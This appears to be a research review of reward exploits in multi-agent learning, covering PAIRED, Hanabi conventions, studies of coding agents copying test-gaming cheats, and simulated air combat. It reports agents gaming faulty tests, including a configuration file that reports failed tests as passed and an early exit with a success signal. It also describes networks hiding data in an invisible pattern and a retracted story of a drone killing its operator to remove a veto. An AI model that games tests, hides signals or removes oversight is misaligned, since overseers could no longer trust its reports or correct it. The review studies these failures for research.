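PAIRED trains three learners. An adversary designs levels, and two agents, the protagonist and the antagonist, play them. The protagonist is the one the designer wants to train. The adversary's reward is the score gap

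$$U_{\text{antagonist}} - U_{\text{protagonist}},$$

the antagonist also gains from a wider gap, and the protagonist gains from a narrower one. The gap is a stand-in for regret, the difference between the best possible score on a level and the protagonist's score.

The adversary earns nothing for useless levels. On an impossible level both agents score 0, and on a trivial one both might score 10, so the gap is 0 either way. If the antagonist scores 10 and the protagonist 4, the gap is 6. The adversary should therefore look for levels that the antagonist can solve but the protagonist can't yet.

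Dennis and colleagues also tried PAIRED on a simulated robot that was learning to move. The adversary changed the resistance of a joint during the episode instead of designing a level in advance. Dharna and colleagues report that training failed because the adversary seemed to tell the two agents apart. It applied noticeably stronger forces to the protagonist and made things easier for the antagonist. The performance gap between them widened, but it no longer reflected what the protagonist still had to learn.

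Dennis and colleagues did not establish how the adversary told the two agents apart. The agents may have begun to move differently, so that the robot's current state showed which of them was in control and the adversary could push harder in states typical of the protagonist. The antagonist might also have learned to return to states that the adversary could recognise.

Only the second possibility involves two agents actively coordinating. In the first, the antagonist just moves in its own way and benefits, so "collusion" may be too strong a word. A fairly simple experiment could help distinguish the two by recording the forces that the adversary chose for one agent and applying the same forces to the other. If the gap disappeared, the adversary's reactions during the episode had caused it. In the level-design version, both agents play the same level, so the adversary can't react differently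 to each one.

This is a reward exploit by the definitions used here, because the score gap measured regret only when both agents faced the same conditions, and nothing in the reward ensured that they did.

### Private conventions

Teammates can coordinate too narrowly. The standard example is Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players hold their cards facing outwards, so each player sees every hand except their own. Players share a limited supply of hints, and each hint can only point out all the cards of one colour or one number in a teammate's hand. The team scores up to 25 points by playing cards in the right order, and the third wrong card ends the game.

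Good players give hints extra meaning. "These cards are red" might mean "play your newest card". Almost any code works as long as both players use it. In self-play they always do, because the code develops on both sides at once, usually in a single network that plays both seats. Another training run of the same algorithm, starting from different random numbers, may settle on a code in which "red" means "throw away your oldest card".

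Agents trained this way have scored close to the maximum with their usual partners but only a few points with agents from other training runs. A new partner misreads a hint and plays the wrong card. The two can't easily correct the misunderstanding during a game, because neither has ever played with an agent that gave hints different meanings, so neither has learned to recognise when this is happening.

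In 2020 Hengyuan Hu, Jakob Foerster and two colleagues proposed a remedy called Other-Play. Their example is a game in which two strangers each choose one of ten levers and get a reward only if they choose the same one. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Self-play settles on one of the nine and earns 1 per game. But strangers who have each settled on one of the nine match only one time in nine, for an average of 0.11. They would do better if both chose the tenth lever, which would earn them 0.9.

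Other-Play gets agents to do this by randomly relabelling one partner's view during training, using only relabellings $\phi$ that leave the game itself unchanged:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{\phi}\left[J(\pi, \phi(\pi))\right]$$

If the policy is "always pull lever 3", the relabelled partner pulls a random one of the nine and the pair scores 0.11 on average. The policy "pull the 0.9 lever" works under every relabelling. In Hanabi the relabellings swap the colours, so a code in which red and blue mean different things stops working. Agents trained with these relabellings in separate runs play together much better.

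The designer has to know these symmetries beforehand, and Other-Play removes only the conventions that break them. A rule such as "a colour hint means play, a number hint means keep" applies to all colours equally, so the shuffling doesn't remove it, even though another team might use the opposite rule.

A private convention between teammates is the cooperative counterpart of an opponent exploit, because both depend on what one particular agent has learned. Whether it counts as an exploit depends on what the designer wanted. It is good teamwork if the team will always run the same software, but if the agents were meant to work with a replacement or a human, the training score overstates what they can do.

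Codes like this can also arise between networks that don't take actions. Dharna and colleagues include a case in which Chu and colleagues (2017) trained one network to turn aerial photos into maps and a second to turn the maps back into photos. The reconstructions were almost perfect, even though maps leave out most of a photo's detail. The first network had hidden the missing detail in the maps as a faint pattern that people couldn't see, and the second had learned to read it. For example, black dots on a white roof reappeared in the right places, although the roof looked plain grey on the map.

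### Copying through text

Language-model agents, which are large language models with tools for tasks such as editing files and running programs, can pick up an exploit by reading a teammate's code. The trick is then in the agent's input, so the agent can repeat it without a reward signal adjusting its network. Control policies that train together can't copy each other this way, because they take in positions and speeds and put out motor commands. An exploit spreads among them when the training algorithm changes their weights, which affects the whole team at once if the agents share a network. Results about copying through text therefore don't carry over to drone policies.

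In the largest study of such copying, *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (November 2026), Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it worked. Each agent received a programming problem and a set of tests, one of which expected a wrong answer. The instructions forbade writing special code to pass a test. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the faulty test, or stop and report the problem. A cheating agent wrote code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

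Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 with a shared record of every agent's earlier code, labelled "accepted" if it had passed the tests. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Teams also cheated more in the first round, when the record was still empty, with 33% doing so. Vaid found that the cause was a single sentence in the team instructions rather than team membership itself. The sentence told agents that the system would accept any submission that passed the tests they could see. Lone agents that received it cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents without it cheated in 4 of 68.

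The acceptance sentence also affects the headline comparison. The lone agents, 7% of which cheated, had seen neither that sentence nor an accepted cheat, so the rise to 94% combines the effects of both. An experiment that varied only the number of accepted cheats in the record gives a cleaner estimate of their effect, which is still large. Among gpt-5.6-luna agents, 44% cheated when the record held no accepted cheat and 96% when it held one. The same change took gpt-4.1 from 9% to 86% and gpt-5.6-terra from 17% to 58%.

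Vaid suggests two explanations. The label may act as permission, or the cheat may show the agent a method that works. Evidence supports both. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when agents saw a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance. This suggests the label acted as permission, but 68% is still high for a cheat that carries a penalty. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated. Agents seem to learn how to cheat from code left on display, even when the cheat was rejected.

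Warnings worked well if they came early. After a teammate pointed out the faulty test in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated when the record carried no labels, compared with 82% when the cheat was already labelled as accepted in the record.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round. On the first problem, cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. But on the second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated, so a planted cheater does not always make cheating spread.

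One model, Claude Opus 5.5, never cheated. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a cheat that had been accepted.

It would be premature to credit the developer's training in general for this. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, found almost the reverse ordering a month earlier. They first produced cheats by reinforcement learning. They gave small open models documents about how the testing software worked and then rewarded them for passing tests that a program could trick. One model learned to add a configuration file that reported failed tests as passed. Another learned to end the test program early with a success signal. Hu and colleagues then showed ten of these submissions to other models as reference code for new tasks:

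| Model reading the code | Copied the configuration file | Copied the early exit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.9% | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.5% | 14.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 40.9% | 15.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17.4% | 12.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | 0.0% |

The configuration file probably spread more widely because it looks like ordinary test infrastructure, while a command to exit has no obvious purpose in a solution. Low copying rates don't always indicate good conduct, since some of the weaker models may have been unable to reproduce the trick. Together, the two studies show that copying depends heavily on the model, the trick and the setting, and neither supports a general ranking of developers.

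The cheats also began differently. Vaid's agents were released models with fixed weights, and the first cheat came either from a sentence in their instructions or from Vaid planting it. In the experiments by Hu and colleagues, one agent learned the exploit through training and passed it to others through text. When the researchers left out either the documents or the reinforcement learning, the source agents passed on almost nothing.

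Hu and colleagues also removed the original cheater and let clean agents pass code along a chain. Whether the trick survives depends on how much honest code competes with it. Suppose a small fraction $x$ of the passing submissions contain the trick, each agent reads $k$ of them, an agent that sees one trick copies it with probability $\theta$, and honest attempts pass with probability $u$. About $kx$ of the agents see a trick, so the fraction in the next step is roughly

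$$x' \approx R\,x, \qquad R = \frac{k\,\theta}{u}.$$

With $k = 5$ and $\theta = 0.06$, $R$ is 0.5 if honest attempts pass 60% of the time, and the trick dies out. If they pass only 20% of the time, $R$ is 1.5 and the trick spreads. This fits the experiments. Over the full set of tasks, honest solutions generally diluted the cheats, but on hard tasks the cheats persisted in several chains. In some chains of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents, the cheats became more common and the comments justifying them became more persuasive.

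Researchers do not yet know how often a first cheat arises in deployed groups of agents. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and leaves this question to future research.

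## Which exploits require more than one agent?

An agent does not need a team to cheat on a faulty test, although Vaid found that a teammate's accepted cheat made it far more likely to. A Hanabi player, by contrast, cannot have a private code without a partner. So "requires more than one agent" can mean several things, and three questions help to separate them:

1. Would the behaviour work for one learning agent in an empty world, or in a scripted world where everybody else follows fixed rules?
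2. Would it earn extra reward there?
3. Would a lone learner be likely to find it there?

An exploit needs no other learners if a lone agent could carry it out, would be rewarded for it and would be likely to discover it. Exploits that a lone agent could not carry out depend most strongly on other agents. If a lone agent could carry out an exploit and be rewarded for it, but would rarely discover it, the exploit depends on other agents only for its discovery.

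### Freezing the other agents

A scripted world can include trained policies that have stopped learning, because they are also sets of fixed rules. This greatly narrows the claim that some exploits occur only with several agents.

Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, states the argument as a proposition. Take a Markov game and fix the policies of all the agents except agent $i$. That agent then faces a Markov decision process, the ordinary single-agent problem, with the transition rule

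$$P_i(s' \mid s, a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} P(s' \mid s, a_i, a_{-i}) \prod_{j \neq i} \pi_j(a_j \mid s).$$

The formula and the reward both average over everything the other agents might do, weighted by how likely they are to do it. The optimal policy in this single-agent problem is a best response to them.

Suppose a drone has to fly through one of two gates, and a guard with a frozen policy blocks the left gate 80% of the time and the right gate otherwise. A drone that always flies to the right gate gets through 80% of the time. It would face the same problem if wind, rather than a guard, shut one of the gates with those probabilities.

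A best response to fixed opponents is therefore a single-agent exploit of an environment that contains them. The blocker that won by falling down is an example, since it was the only agent learning. Gleave and colleagues set up their attack the same way, treating the victim as part of the environment. They argue that a frozen victim is realistic because developers of safety-critical systems normally validate a model and then freeze it so that retraining cannot introduce new faults.

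Some ordinary training methods also use this reduction. The policy space response oracles family keeps a pool of policies, freezes a mixture of them, trains a best response to that mixture and adds the result to the pool. *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026) describes each round as a single-agent problem in which the opponents' behaviour is treated as part of the environment.

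A worked example by Garrido-Merchán shows how much of an agent's return can come from a weak opponent. In a two-state zero-sum game, one fixed pair of policies gives the first player a return of 6.71, compared with 4.74 under perfect play by both sides. The first player gets the extra 1.97 because the second player is not playing a best response. A return measured against one opponent therefore depends on both policies and doesn't by itself show how good either one is.

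The argument has two conditions:

- **The others must be fixed.** While they learn, the averages in the formula change between episodes, so the agent is chasing a moving target. Garrido-Merchán notes that every run in which the agents learn simultaneously violates this condition.
- **The state must include their memory.** If the guard alternates between gates, the drone's chances depend on which gate the guard blocked last. If the drone cannot see this, it still has a single-agent problem, but a partially observed one in which it must infer the guard's memory from its behaviour.

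The condition about memory matters for real attacks. The runner that fell over in front of the blocker had a network without memory, but the sumo wrestlers that Gleave and colleagues attacked had networks with it, so their adversary's problem was, strictly speaking, partially observed. The adversary still beat one of the wrestlers most of the time, so hidden memory doesn't necessarily prevent an attack.

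### What the argument leaves

Freezing the other agents' policies shows which choices are open to one agent at one moment. It doesn't show changes that several agents have to make together, or explain how the frozen policies developed.

Garrido-Merchán illustrates joint changes with a game in which two agents share the payoff:

| | Partner plays A | Partner plays B | Partner plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
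| **Agent plays A** | 10 | −20 | 0 |
| **Agent plays B** | −20 | 6 | 0 |
| **Agent plays C** | 0 | 0 | 4 |

If both agents play C, neither can gain by changing alone, because any other action reduces the payoff to 0. Both would gain by switching to A together. Suppose A is an exploit, such as two robots pressing on a simulated wall from opposite sides until it gives way. A robot trained with a frozen partner that plays C would never discover it.

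Robots that learn separately would probably miss it too, for the same reason that agents in the hunting game learned to leave the prey alone. Against a partner that still acts at random, A is worth −3.3 on average, B −4.7 and C 1.3, so both learn to play C. Giving them the same network doesn't remove the obstacle if each still draws its own action at random. If both play A with probability $p$ and C otherwise, their expected payoff is

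$$10p^2 + 4(1-p)^2,$$

which falls until $p$ reaches 2/7. Training that improves the policy in small steps would push $p$ back to zero from any lower starting point. A single controller that picks both actions finds A immediately. So an exploit that needs several agents to act at once can be harder to find than one that needs a single agent, and separate learning gives some accidental protection against it.

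Garrido-Merchán points out that when all agents share one reward and see the whole state, planning for the team is a single-agent problem with a larger set of actions. Under those conditions, a single controller directing every unit could farm shields as well as a StarCraft team could, so the exploit isn't unique to multi-agent systems. The best achievable return is the same in both cases, but agents choosing separately may not reach it. If several joint plans are equally good, each agent may pick its part from a different one.

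Assigning credit among teammates raises a similar problem. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) distinguishes this from single-agent credit assignment, in which a learner only has to decide which of its own past actions mattered. Agents on a team also have difficulty telling a teammate's experiments from random events in the environment.

Lazy agents can appear whenever at least two bodies share a reward, even if a single learner controls them all. *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Sunehag, Lever and colleagues, 2017) found the problem in teams with fully centralised training as well as in teams of separate learners, so one learner can evidently control two bodies and leave one of them idle.

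Collusion may also, in some cases, be a single-agent exploit. If PAIRED's adversary told the two agents apart only by how they moved, it could have done so with both agents' policies fixed, and it alone would have been exploiting a badly designed comparison. Signalling by the antagonist would have required two learners that adapted to each other.

Private conventions are similar, because an agent can learn a frozen partner's code as it would learn the rules of a game. The reduction doesn't explain where the code came from when both partners started out acting at random. It also doesn't explain an arms race, in which each side keeps changing which flaws are worth using.

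### Box surfing and seven other cases

Box surfing requires a ramp, a box and an agent that can move itself even when it isn't standing on the floor. A lone agent in OpenAI's hide-and-seek arena would have had all three, so it could have surfed. But surfing would not have increased its reward, because a seeker's reward depends on seeing hiders.

Even with hiders in the arena, surfing is useful in only a few situations. If the hiders are out in the open, a seeker does better to run at them. If they are in a fort and a ramp is loose, the seeker can drag the ramp over. Surfing becomes useful when the hiders have built a fort and locked the ramps far away but left a box unlocked. The arms race between the teams first produced this situation, then made it less common once the hiders locked the boxes too. The usefulness of surfing therefore changed even though the movement rule stayed the same.

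A designer could build the same situation by hand, with a motionless hider in a closed fort, two locked ramps at the edge and a loose box. A lone seeker would then benefit from surfing, but a beginner rewarded only for seeing the hider would probably not discover it in any reasonable time. In the project with a hider that never moved, a seeker did learn to use a ramp, but its training method helped by gradually making the task harder. Surfing takes more steps than using a ramp, and even OpenAI's seekers, which could already handle boxes and ramps, were slow to find it. A lone beginner might find it if training included a series of easier starting positions.

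The comparison with curiosity-driven agents doesn't show whether box surfing requires more than one agent. Baker and colleagues measured how far agents and boxes moved, and you can't tell from those distances whether an agent surfed on a box or dragged it.

The table applies the test to eight cases. "Alone" means with no other learner present, although there may be scripted or frozen agents.

| Exploit | Would it work alone? | Would it pay? | Would a lone learner find it? | What other agents contribute |
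|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sims's twitching swimmers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| Farming shields in StarCraft | Yes, against a scripted enemy | Yes | Probably | Nothing essential |
| Copied cheat on a faulty test | Yes | Yes | Seldom | An example to copy |
| Box surfing | Yes | Only with a fort and locked ramps | Probably not | The fort and the locks |
| Blocker that falls down | Only against a trained runner | Yes | Yes | A victim with a blind spot |
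| Idle team member | Only beside a working teammate | Yes | Yes | Reward that somebody else earns |
| Private code in Hanabi | Only with a partner | Yes | Yes, if the partner already has a code | A code that no person wrote |
| PAIRED's unfair adversary | Only with two agents to compare | Yes | Probably, if the two move differently | Possibly a signal |

Several entries are judgements, because few of these experiments had a single-agent version. Shield farming closely resembles an exploit in the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Dharna and colleagues describe a lone agent that found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It scored 20% more than human players on average without finishing the race. Recharging shields and reappearing targets both let an agent earn reward repeatedly, which supports the "probably" in the table.

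Only the last four exploits in the table require a second agent, and for most of those a frozen one is enough. Box surfing, the best-known case, needs only one agent.

### How published taxonomies divide the cases

Manheim (2019), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, defines a multi-agent failure from the side of the agent that suffers it. An agent that could do well in some circumstances harms its own outcome because of what other agents do. In the case of the falling blocker, the failure in this sense is the runner's, while the exploit is the blocker's. Manheim lists five kinds:

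- accidental steering, in which several agents together push a system into a state where one or more of their own measures stop tracking their goals;
- coordination failure, in which agents with compatible goals get in each other's way;
- adversarial optimisation, in which an opponent looks for situations that a victim's model handles badly;
- input spoofing and filtering, in which an opponent feeds a victim false data or hides true data;
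- goal co-option, in which an opponent changes the system that a victim runs on, for example by editing its reward.

The falling blocker fits adversarial optimisation well. Accidental steering is closest to the frozen-agents argument, because Manheim says it looks much like a single-agent failure and differs only in that the agents don't anticipate one another. In the model behind it, no agent can cross the threshold alone. If the threshold is 10 and each of three agents can add 4, every agent passes a test on its own, but together they reach 12. An example would be a swarm of drones that crowds together until the physics engine runs out of memory for contacts. This requires enough drones, but they don't have to be separate learners.

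Manheim's list mostly covers cases with two parties and explicitly excludes agents that coordinate to manipulate a system. If PAIRED's unfair adversary did depend on signals, it would fall outside the list.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) divides failures by the agents' goals and the behavior the designer intends. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to cooperate. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to cooperate where all could gain. In collusion, agents cooperate where they shouldn't. Seven risk factors, including selection pressures and network effects, can lead to any of these failures.

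The taxonomy's rule for what to include is close to the test used here. It leaves out a risk if it could arise in essentially the same way with one AI system, which would exclude Sims's swimmers and, arguably, shield farming. But it also counts as collusion any cooperation between agents with compatible interests that the designer doesn't want, and a StarCraft team that farms shields fits that description. Whether shield farming belongs in the taxonomy therefore depends on whether one thinks of the team as several agents or as one agent controlling several units.

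The two sortings agree on private conventions. Hammond and colleagues list incompatible strategies and credit assignment under miscoordination, and test the first with a driving experiment. They trained one language model to follow the American rule of pulling over to the right for emergency vehicles and another to follow an Indian convention of pulling over to the left. Together, the two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. Because the researchers deliberately trained the models on conflicting conventions, the result shows how bad a mismatch can be but gives little evidence of how often one would arise.

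Exploits that target an opponent are harder to classify. Hammond and colleagues treat failures that come from an agent's vulnerabilities under their risk factors, outside their three main kinds of failure. This makes sense if finding the best response to a victim whose policy is frozen is a single-agent problem.

*Institutional AI* (2026) adds another division to the same taxonomy. It calls miscoordination a "proper failure" because the agents don't reach their objectives, and treats conflict and collusion as results of agents successfully maximising what they want. This distinction helps identify exploits, which have to raise measured reward. Two robots that block each other in a doorway have a coordination problem, but neither has exploited anything. Partners with a private Hanabi code are harder to classify, because their training score is excellent and the failure appears only when one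 of them gets a new partner.

A stricter formal test comes from Altmann, Schönberger and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in Multi-Agent Systems*. They call a property of a group emergent if

$$F(\pi) \neq F(\pi_1) \wedge \dots \wedge F(\pi_N),$$

where $F$ is true when behaviour meets the specification, $\pi$ is the group's joint policy and $\wedge$ means "and". A dangerous case is one in which every member passes and the group fails. One of their examples has two agents in adjoining rooms, each of which must reach a target in the other's room through a narrow opening. Either agent can plan a good route while ignoring the other, but the routes meet in the opening.

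Altmann and colleagues' test is clear, but it applies only to finished policies. A surfing seeker would break a rule against moving without a foothold even if it were alone, so the test would not count surfing as emergent. The formula leaves out the history of forts and locked ramps that made surfing worthwhile.

### A matter of degree?

A sceptic could argue that no exploit is unique to groups, because other agents only make exploits more or less likely. The frozen-agents argument supports this view, as does a footnote in which Altmann and colleagues remark that their formalism could treat the environment as one more agent. If one can treat agents as part of the environment and the environment as an agent, the number of agents depends partly on how one describes the system.

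Vaid's experiments also suggest that a planted cheat, which is just text in a file, has most of its effect no matter who wrote it. When lone agents saw a working cheat as an anonymous snippet of code, the number that cheated rose from 4 of 60 to 12 of 60. Attributing the snippet to a teammate whose work had been accepted made no difference. In another comparison, all 84 agents copied a cheat labelled as a teammate's, but 72 of 84 also repeated it when it was labelled as their own earlier attempt.

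The sceptic is right about copied cheats and box surfing, but the size of the difference still matters. Single-agent tests of the model that Vaid used most would have found cheating in 7% of cases, which a developer could easily have taken for a minor problem. To find box surfing with scripted agents, a designer would also have to think of the relevant situation first. OpenAI's researchers believed that locked ramps would end the game, so they would have had no reason to build an arena for testing what came next.

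Other exploits strictly require more than one agent. However long it trains, an agent with one body and its own reward has no teammate whose rewards it can share and no partner whose behavior it can misread. Some effects on whole systems also require several agents. Hu and colleagues found that cheating can bias which agent a system picks for a task, which can happen only if the system has more than one agent to pick from.

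## What unintended behaviour has been reported in simulated air combat and drone swarms?

Most of the exploits described so far come from games. Much less has been reported for aircraft, and the most famous case never happened. The research includes a contest in which simulated fighters won with attacks that human pilots avoid, a study of team air combat in which several rewards went wrong, and a comparison of two rewards for drones that track other drones. The researchers do not call any of this behaviour an exploit.

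### The drone that attacked its operator

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London about a simulated drone. It earned points for destroying air-defence missile sites, but a human operator had to approve each strike. In his account, the drone killed the operator when the operator refused permission. After further training taught it not to kill the operator, it destroyed the tower that carried the operator's orders.

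The story spread widely. Hamilton then told the Society that he had misspoken, that the scenario was a thought experiment from outside the military, and that the Air Force had never run such a simulation.

The reasoning in the story is sound enough, because a drone rewarded for destroying sites and not penalised for disobedience does benefit from removing the operator's veto. But it could learn this only if the simulator's designers had let weapons kill the operator and let the drone fire freely afterwards. The simulators described below have no operator.

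### Head-on attacks in AlphaDogfight

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the AlphaDogfight Trials in 2019 and 2020 to test whether software could learn close-range air combat. Eight teams entered agents that flew simulated F-16s one-on-one. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes the contest for the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, which built the simulator. In the final, Heron Systems' agent beat Lockheed Martin's by 16 kills to 4. It then beat a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course 5–0, mostly with quick kills as the aircraft met.

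Pilots normally try to get behind an opponent and stay there. The Georgia Tech Research Institute (GTRI), which also entered a team, describes Heron's shots from the front as difficult and not typical of fighter pilots. The U.S. Air Force forbids such shots in training. Its *Air Operations Rules and Procedures* (2022) requires an attacker to break off a gun attack on another fighter when the attacker is more than 135 degrees off the target's tail and within 9,000 feet. The simulated gun worked only between 500 and 3,000 feet, so every head-on shot in the trials would have broken this rule. The rule applies only to training, so it doesn't make the tactic wrong in combat.

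The runner-up's paper helps to explain why agents attacked this way. Pope, Ide and colleagues (2023), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, write that the simulator did not model individual shots. An aircraft simply lost health whenever it was inside a narrow cone in front of its opponent's nose. The damage per second was

$$D = \frac{3000 - d}{2500} \quad \text{for } 500 \le d \le 3000,$$

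where $d$ is the distance in feet. Nothing in the formula depends on the direction of the attack.

Two aircraft flying straight at each other at 370 knots each would cross the 2,500 feet of gun range in about 2 seconds, while the damage rate climbs from 0 to 1. An attacker that keeps its aim throughout deals 1 point of damage, which is enough to win in a single pass if aircraft start with 1 point of health.

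To do this, the attacker has to keep its nose within 1 degree of the target, which is very hard for a person at that speed. The simulator gave the agents the opponent's exact position, velocity, orientation and health, without sensor noise, and they could adjust their controls 50 times a second. DeMay and colleagues call this perfect information unrealistic. The human pilot wore a virtual-reality headset intended to show matching information, but reading a display is slower than receiving the numbers, and GTRI points out that pilots don't usually train in virtual reality. An aircraft could lose through damage or by dropping below 1,000 feet. Pope and colleagues list no rule about mid-air collisions, so flying straight at an opponent may have carried little risk for an agent.

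Lockheed Martin's agent switched between three policies. One policy's reward depended on the angle from the opponent's tail, and it learned to get behind the opponent. For the two "shooter" policies, the team replaced that term with one that depended only on where the agent's own nose was pointing. These policies learned to attack from all sides, including head on. The team also trained them from different starting positions, so the reward may not explain the whole difference. The combined agent also beat a weapons-course graduate 5–0, with shots from the front and the side.

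Whether this counts as an exploit is debatable. Lockheed Martin's team chose its rewards deliberately, and DeMay and colleagues describe the forward gun attacks as key to Heron's success, not as a flaw. But DARPA wanted to know whether agents could learn the basic manoeuvres that pilots use, and the scoring rewarded something else. The best argument for calling the attacks an environment exploit is that they relied on exact data and a gun that never missed once it was on target. A rematch with noisy data would have tested this argument.

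The results also depended on the simulator in smaller ways. In Lockheed Martin's own tests, 8 of its final agent's 191 wins came from opponents flying too low. Running the same network on a different type of graphics processor changed its outputs by roughly a millionth, which the team suspected was a rounding difference. With the agent making 50 decisions per second, these differences sometimes turned a win into a loss. The team then cut off the later decimals in training.

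### From the simulator to the X-62A

The X-62A is an F-16 that the Air Force modified so that software can fly it. Agents from Air Combat Evolution, the follow-on programme to AlphaDogfight, first flew the aircraft in December 2022, according to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). The first dogfights against a crewed F-16 followed in September 2023.

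By then, the team had made the rules of training flights part of the agents' task. DefenseScoop (2024) quotes a Pentagon update that says the team trained and tested agents for compliance with collision avoidance, combat training rules and clear avenues of fire. Pilots stayed on board to take over if needed. Edwards Air Force Base, which hosted the flights, reports more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software across 21 test flights. The team began with defensive manoeuvres, then moved on to nose-to-nose passes in which the aircraft came as close as 2,000 feet. In the AlphaDogfight simulator, an agent that broke off a head-on pass at that distance would have dealt only 16% of the damage of a full pass.

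Flying's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft* reports that, according to DARPA, the AI broke no training rules during the campaign. That is good evidence about how the agents flew, but not about what they did earlier in the simulator. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that they had taught themselves there in "billions" of runs. The programme manager, Ryan Hefron, declined to tell reporters how the first dogfights ended because the results were classified. He also argued that asking who won misses much of what the tests achieved (Breaking Defense, 2024).

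The X-62A flights did not show how much the agents depended on perfect information. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), written by an Air Force test pilot, notes that the tests did not include real-world sensors or non-cooperative adversaries. The Air Force has since begun testing with real sensors, and *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that agents using an infrared sensor made 27 autonomous intercepts over eight flights. InternetUA's *Американський винищувач із ШІ готують до нових випробувань* (2026) reports that the aircraft is also getting a better radar and that more tests are planned for fiscal years 2027 and 2028.

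*Air Force begins piloted flights, autonomy tests for modified F-16s* (Stassis, 2026) reported in July 2026 that autonomy tests had begun on other F-16s. A human supervises the software in these flights, according to *DARPA and USAF Fly F-16 with VENOM Autonomy Modification* (D'Urso, 2026). AI systems now routinely fly mock dogfights within visual range, and DARPA's next step is combat at longer distances, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge*. The number of successful intercepts shows that the agents can do the task, but not how many training runs went wrong first.

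### Rewards that went wrong in team air combat

These dogfights were all one against one. In *Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Selmonaj, Szehr and colleagues (2025) trained teams using a two-level system. A "commander" policy assigns each aircraft to fight or escape and selects which opponent to attack, while separate fight and escape policies control the aircraft.

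Aircraft in the simulator fly at constant altitude, and only their speed and direction matter. The study assumes perfect information, although each agent's policy receives data on only the nearest aircraft. The two aircraft types are an agile one with rockets and a cannon and a slower one with only a longer-range cannon. The fight policies were trained in two-against-two battles, with one aircraft of each type per team.

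An agent using the fight policy earned between 1 and 2 for destroying an opponent. It lost 2 if an opponent destroyed it, 2 if it destroyed a teammate and 5 if it left the map. The escape policy had the same penalties but no positive rewards. Selmonaj and colleagues then tried four changes:

| Policy | Change to the reward | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Fight | Each agent also gets half of its teammate's reward | Worst performance of the three fight rewards |
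| Fight | The victim of friendly fire also loses 2 | Fewer friendly kills, more draws |
| Escape | +0.1 per step beyond 13 km from opponents, −0.1 within 6 km | Slightly shorter survival |
| Escape | The same, but +0.1 only above 600 knots and −0.1 only below 300 knots | More defeats, and agents left the map more often |

With individual rewards, both types of aircraft earned an average of about 1. When they shared rewards, the agile type earned more and the slower type earned less. Selmonaj and colleagues say this suggests "the potential for lazy agents", in this case the slower aircraft.

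The difference between the two may be larger than it looks. If the agile aircraft earns $r_a$ by itself and the slower one $r_s$, the gap between their rewards after sharing is

$$\left(r_a + \tfrac{1}{2} r_s\right) - \left(r_s + \tfrac{1}{2} r_a\right) = \tfrac{1}{2}(r_a - r_s).$$

If the published averages include the shared part, the gap in what the aircraft earned themselves was twice as wide as the published gap. But a low reward doesn't prove that the slower aircraft was idle. It might have tried and missed, or the enemy might have shot it down more often. Counting how often it fired or approached an opponent would help to distinguish these explanations, but Selmonaj and colleagues don't report such counts for the shared reward. The result is suggestive evidence of a lazy agent, but not a documented case.

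In the friendly-fire experiment, the standard reward already took 2 points from an aircraft that shot a teammate, and the modified reward also penalised the aircraft that was hit. The result therefore doesn't show that agents did better without a penalty for friendly fire. Under the modified reward, friendly kills fell, but so did almost everything else the researchers counted, and more battles ended in a draw. This was probably because aircraft could now lose points for getting in a teammate's way, which made both shooters and potential victims more cautious. The researchers concluded that accepting some risk of friendly fire can improve combat performance. They chose the standard reward because agents trained with it won more battles, although a team's owner might well prefer draws to wins in which its aircraft shot each other down.

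The best-documented failure concerns the escape policy. An agent could collect 0.1 on every step it stayed far from opponents, so 20 steps made up for being shot down and 50 for leaving the map. Selmonaj and colleagues noticed that agents could die and still finish with a positive total. Discounting made this worse. With their discount factor of 0.95, a 2-point penalty 50 steps in the future counts as only

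$$2 \times 0.95^{50} \approx 0.15,$$

while 50 steps of distance rewards are worth about 1.85. When the bonus also required high speed, agents flew out of the map more often. As printed, the bonus requires more than 600 knots, which is the slower aircraft's top speed, so that type could never earn it. The escape reward with only penalties kept agents alive the longest.

This comes close to a reward exploit, because the distance reward was a proxy for survival and agents could get it without surviving. But the evidence doesn't show whether the agents took a riskier path because it gave more reward or were just learning more slowly.

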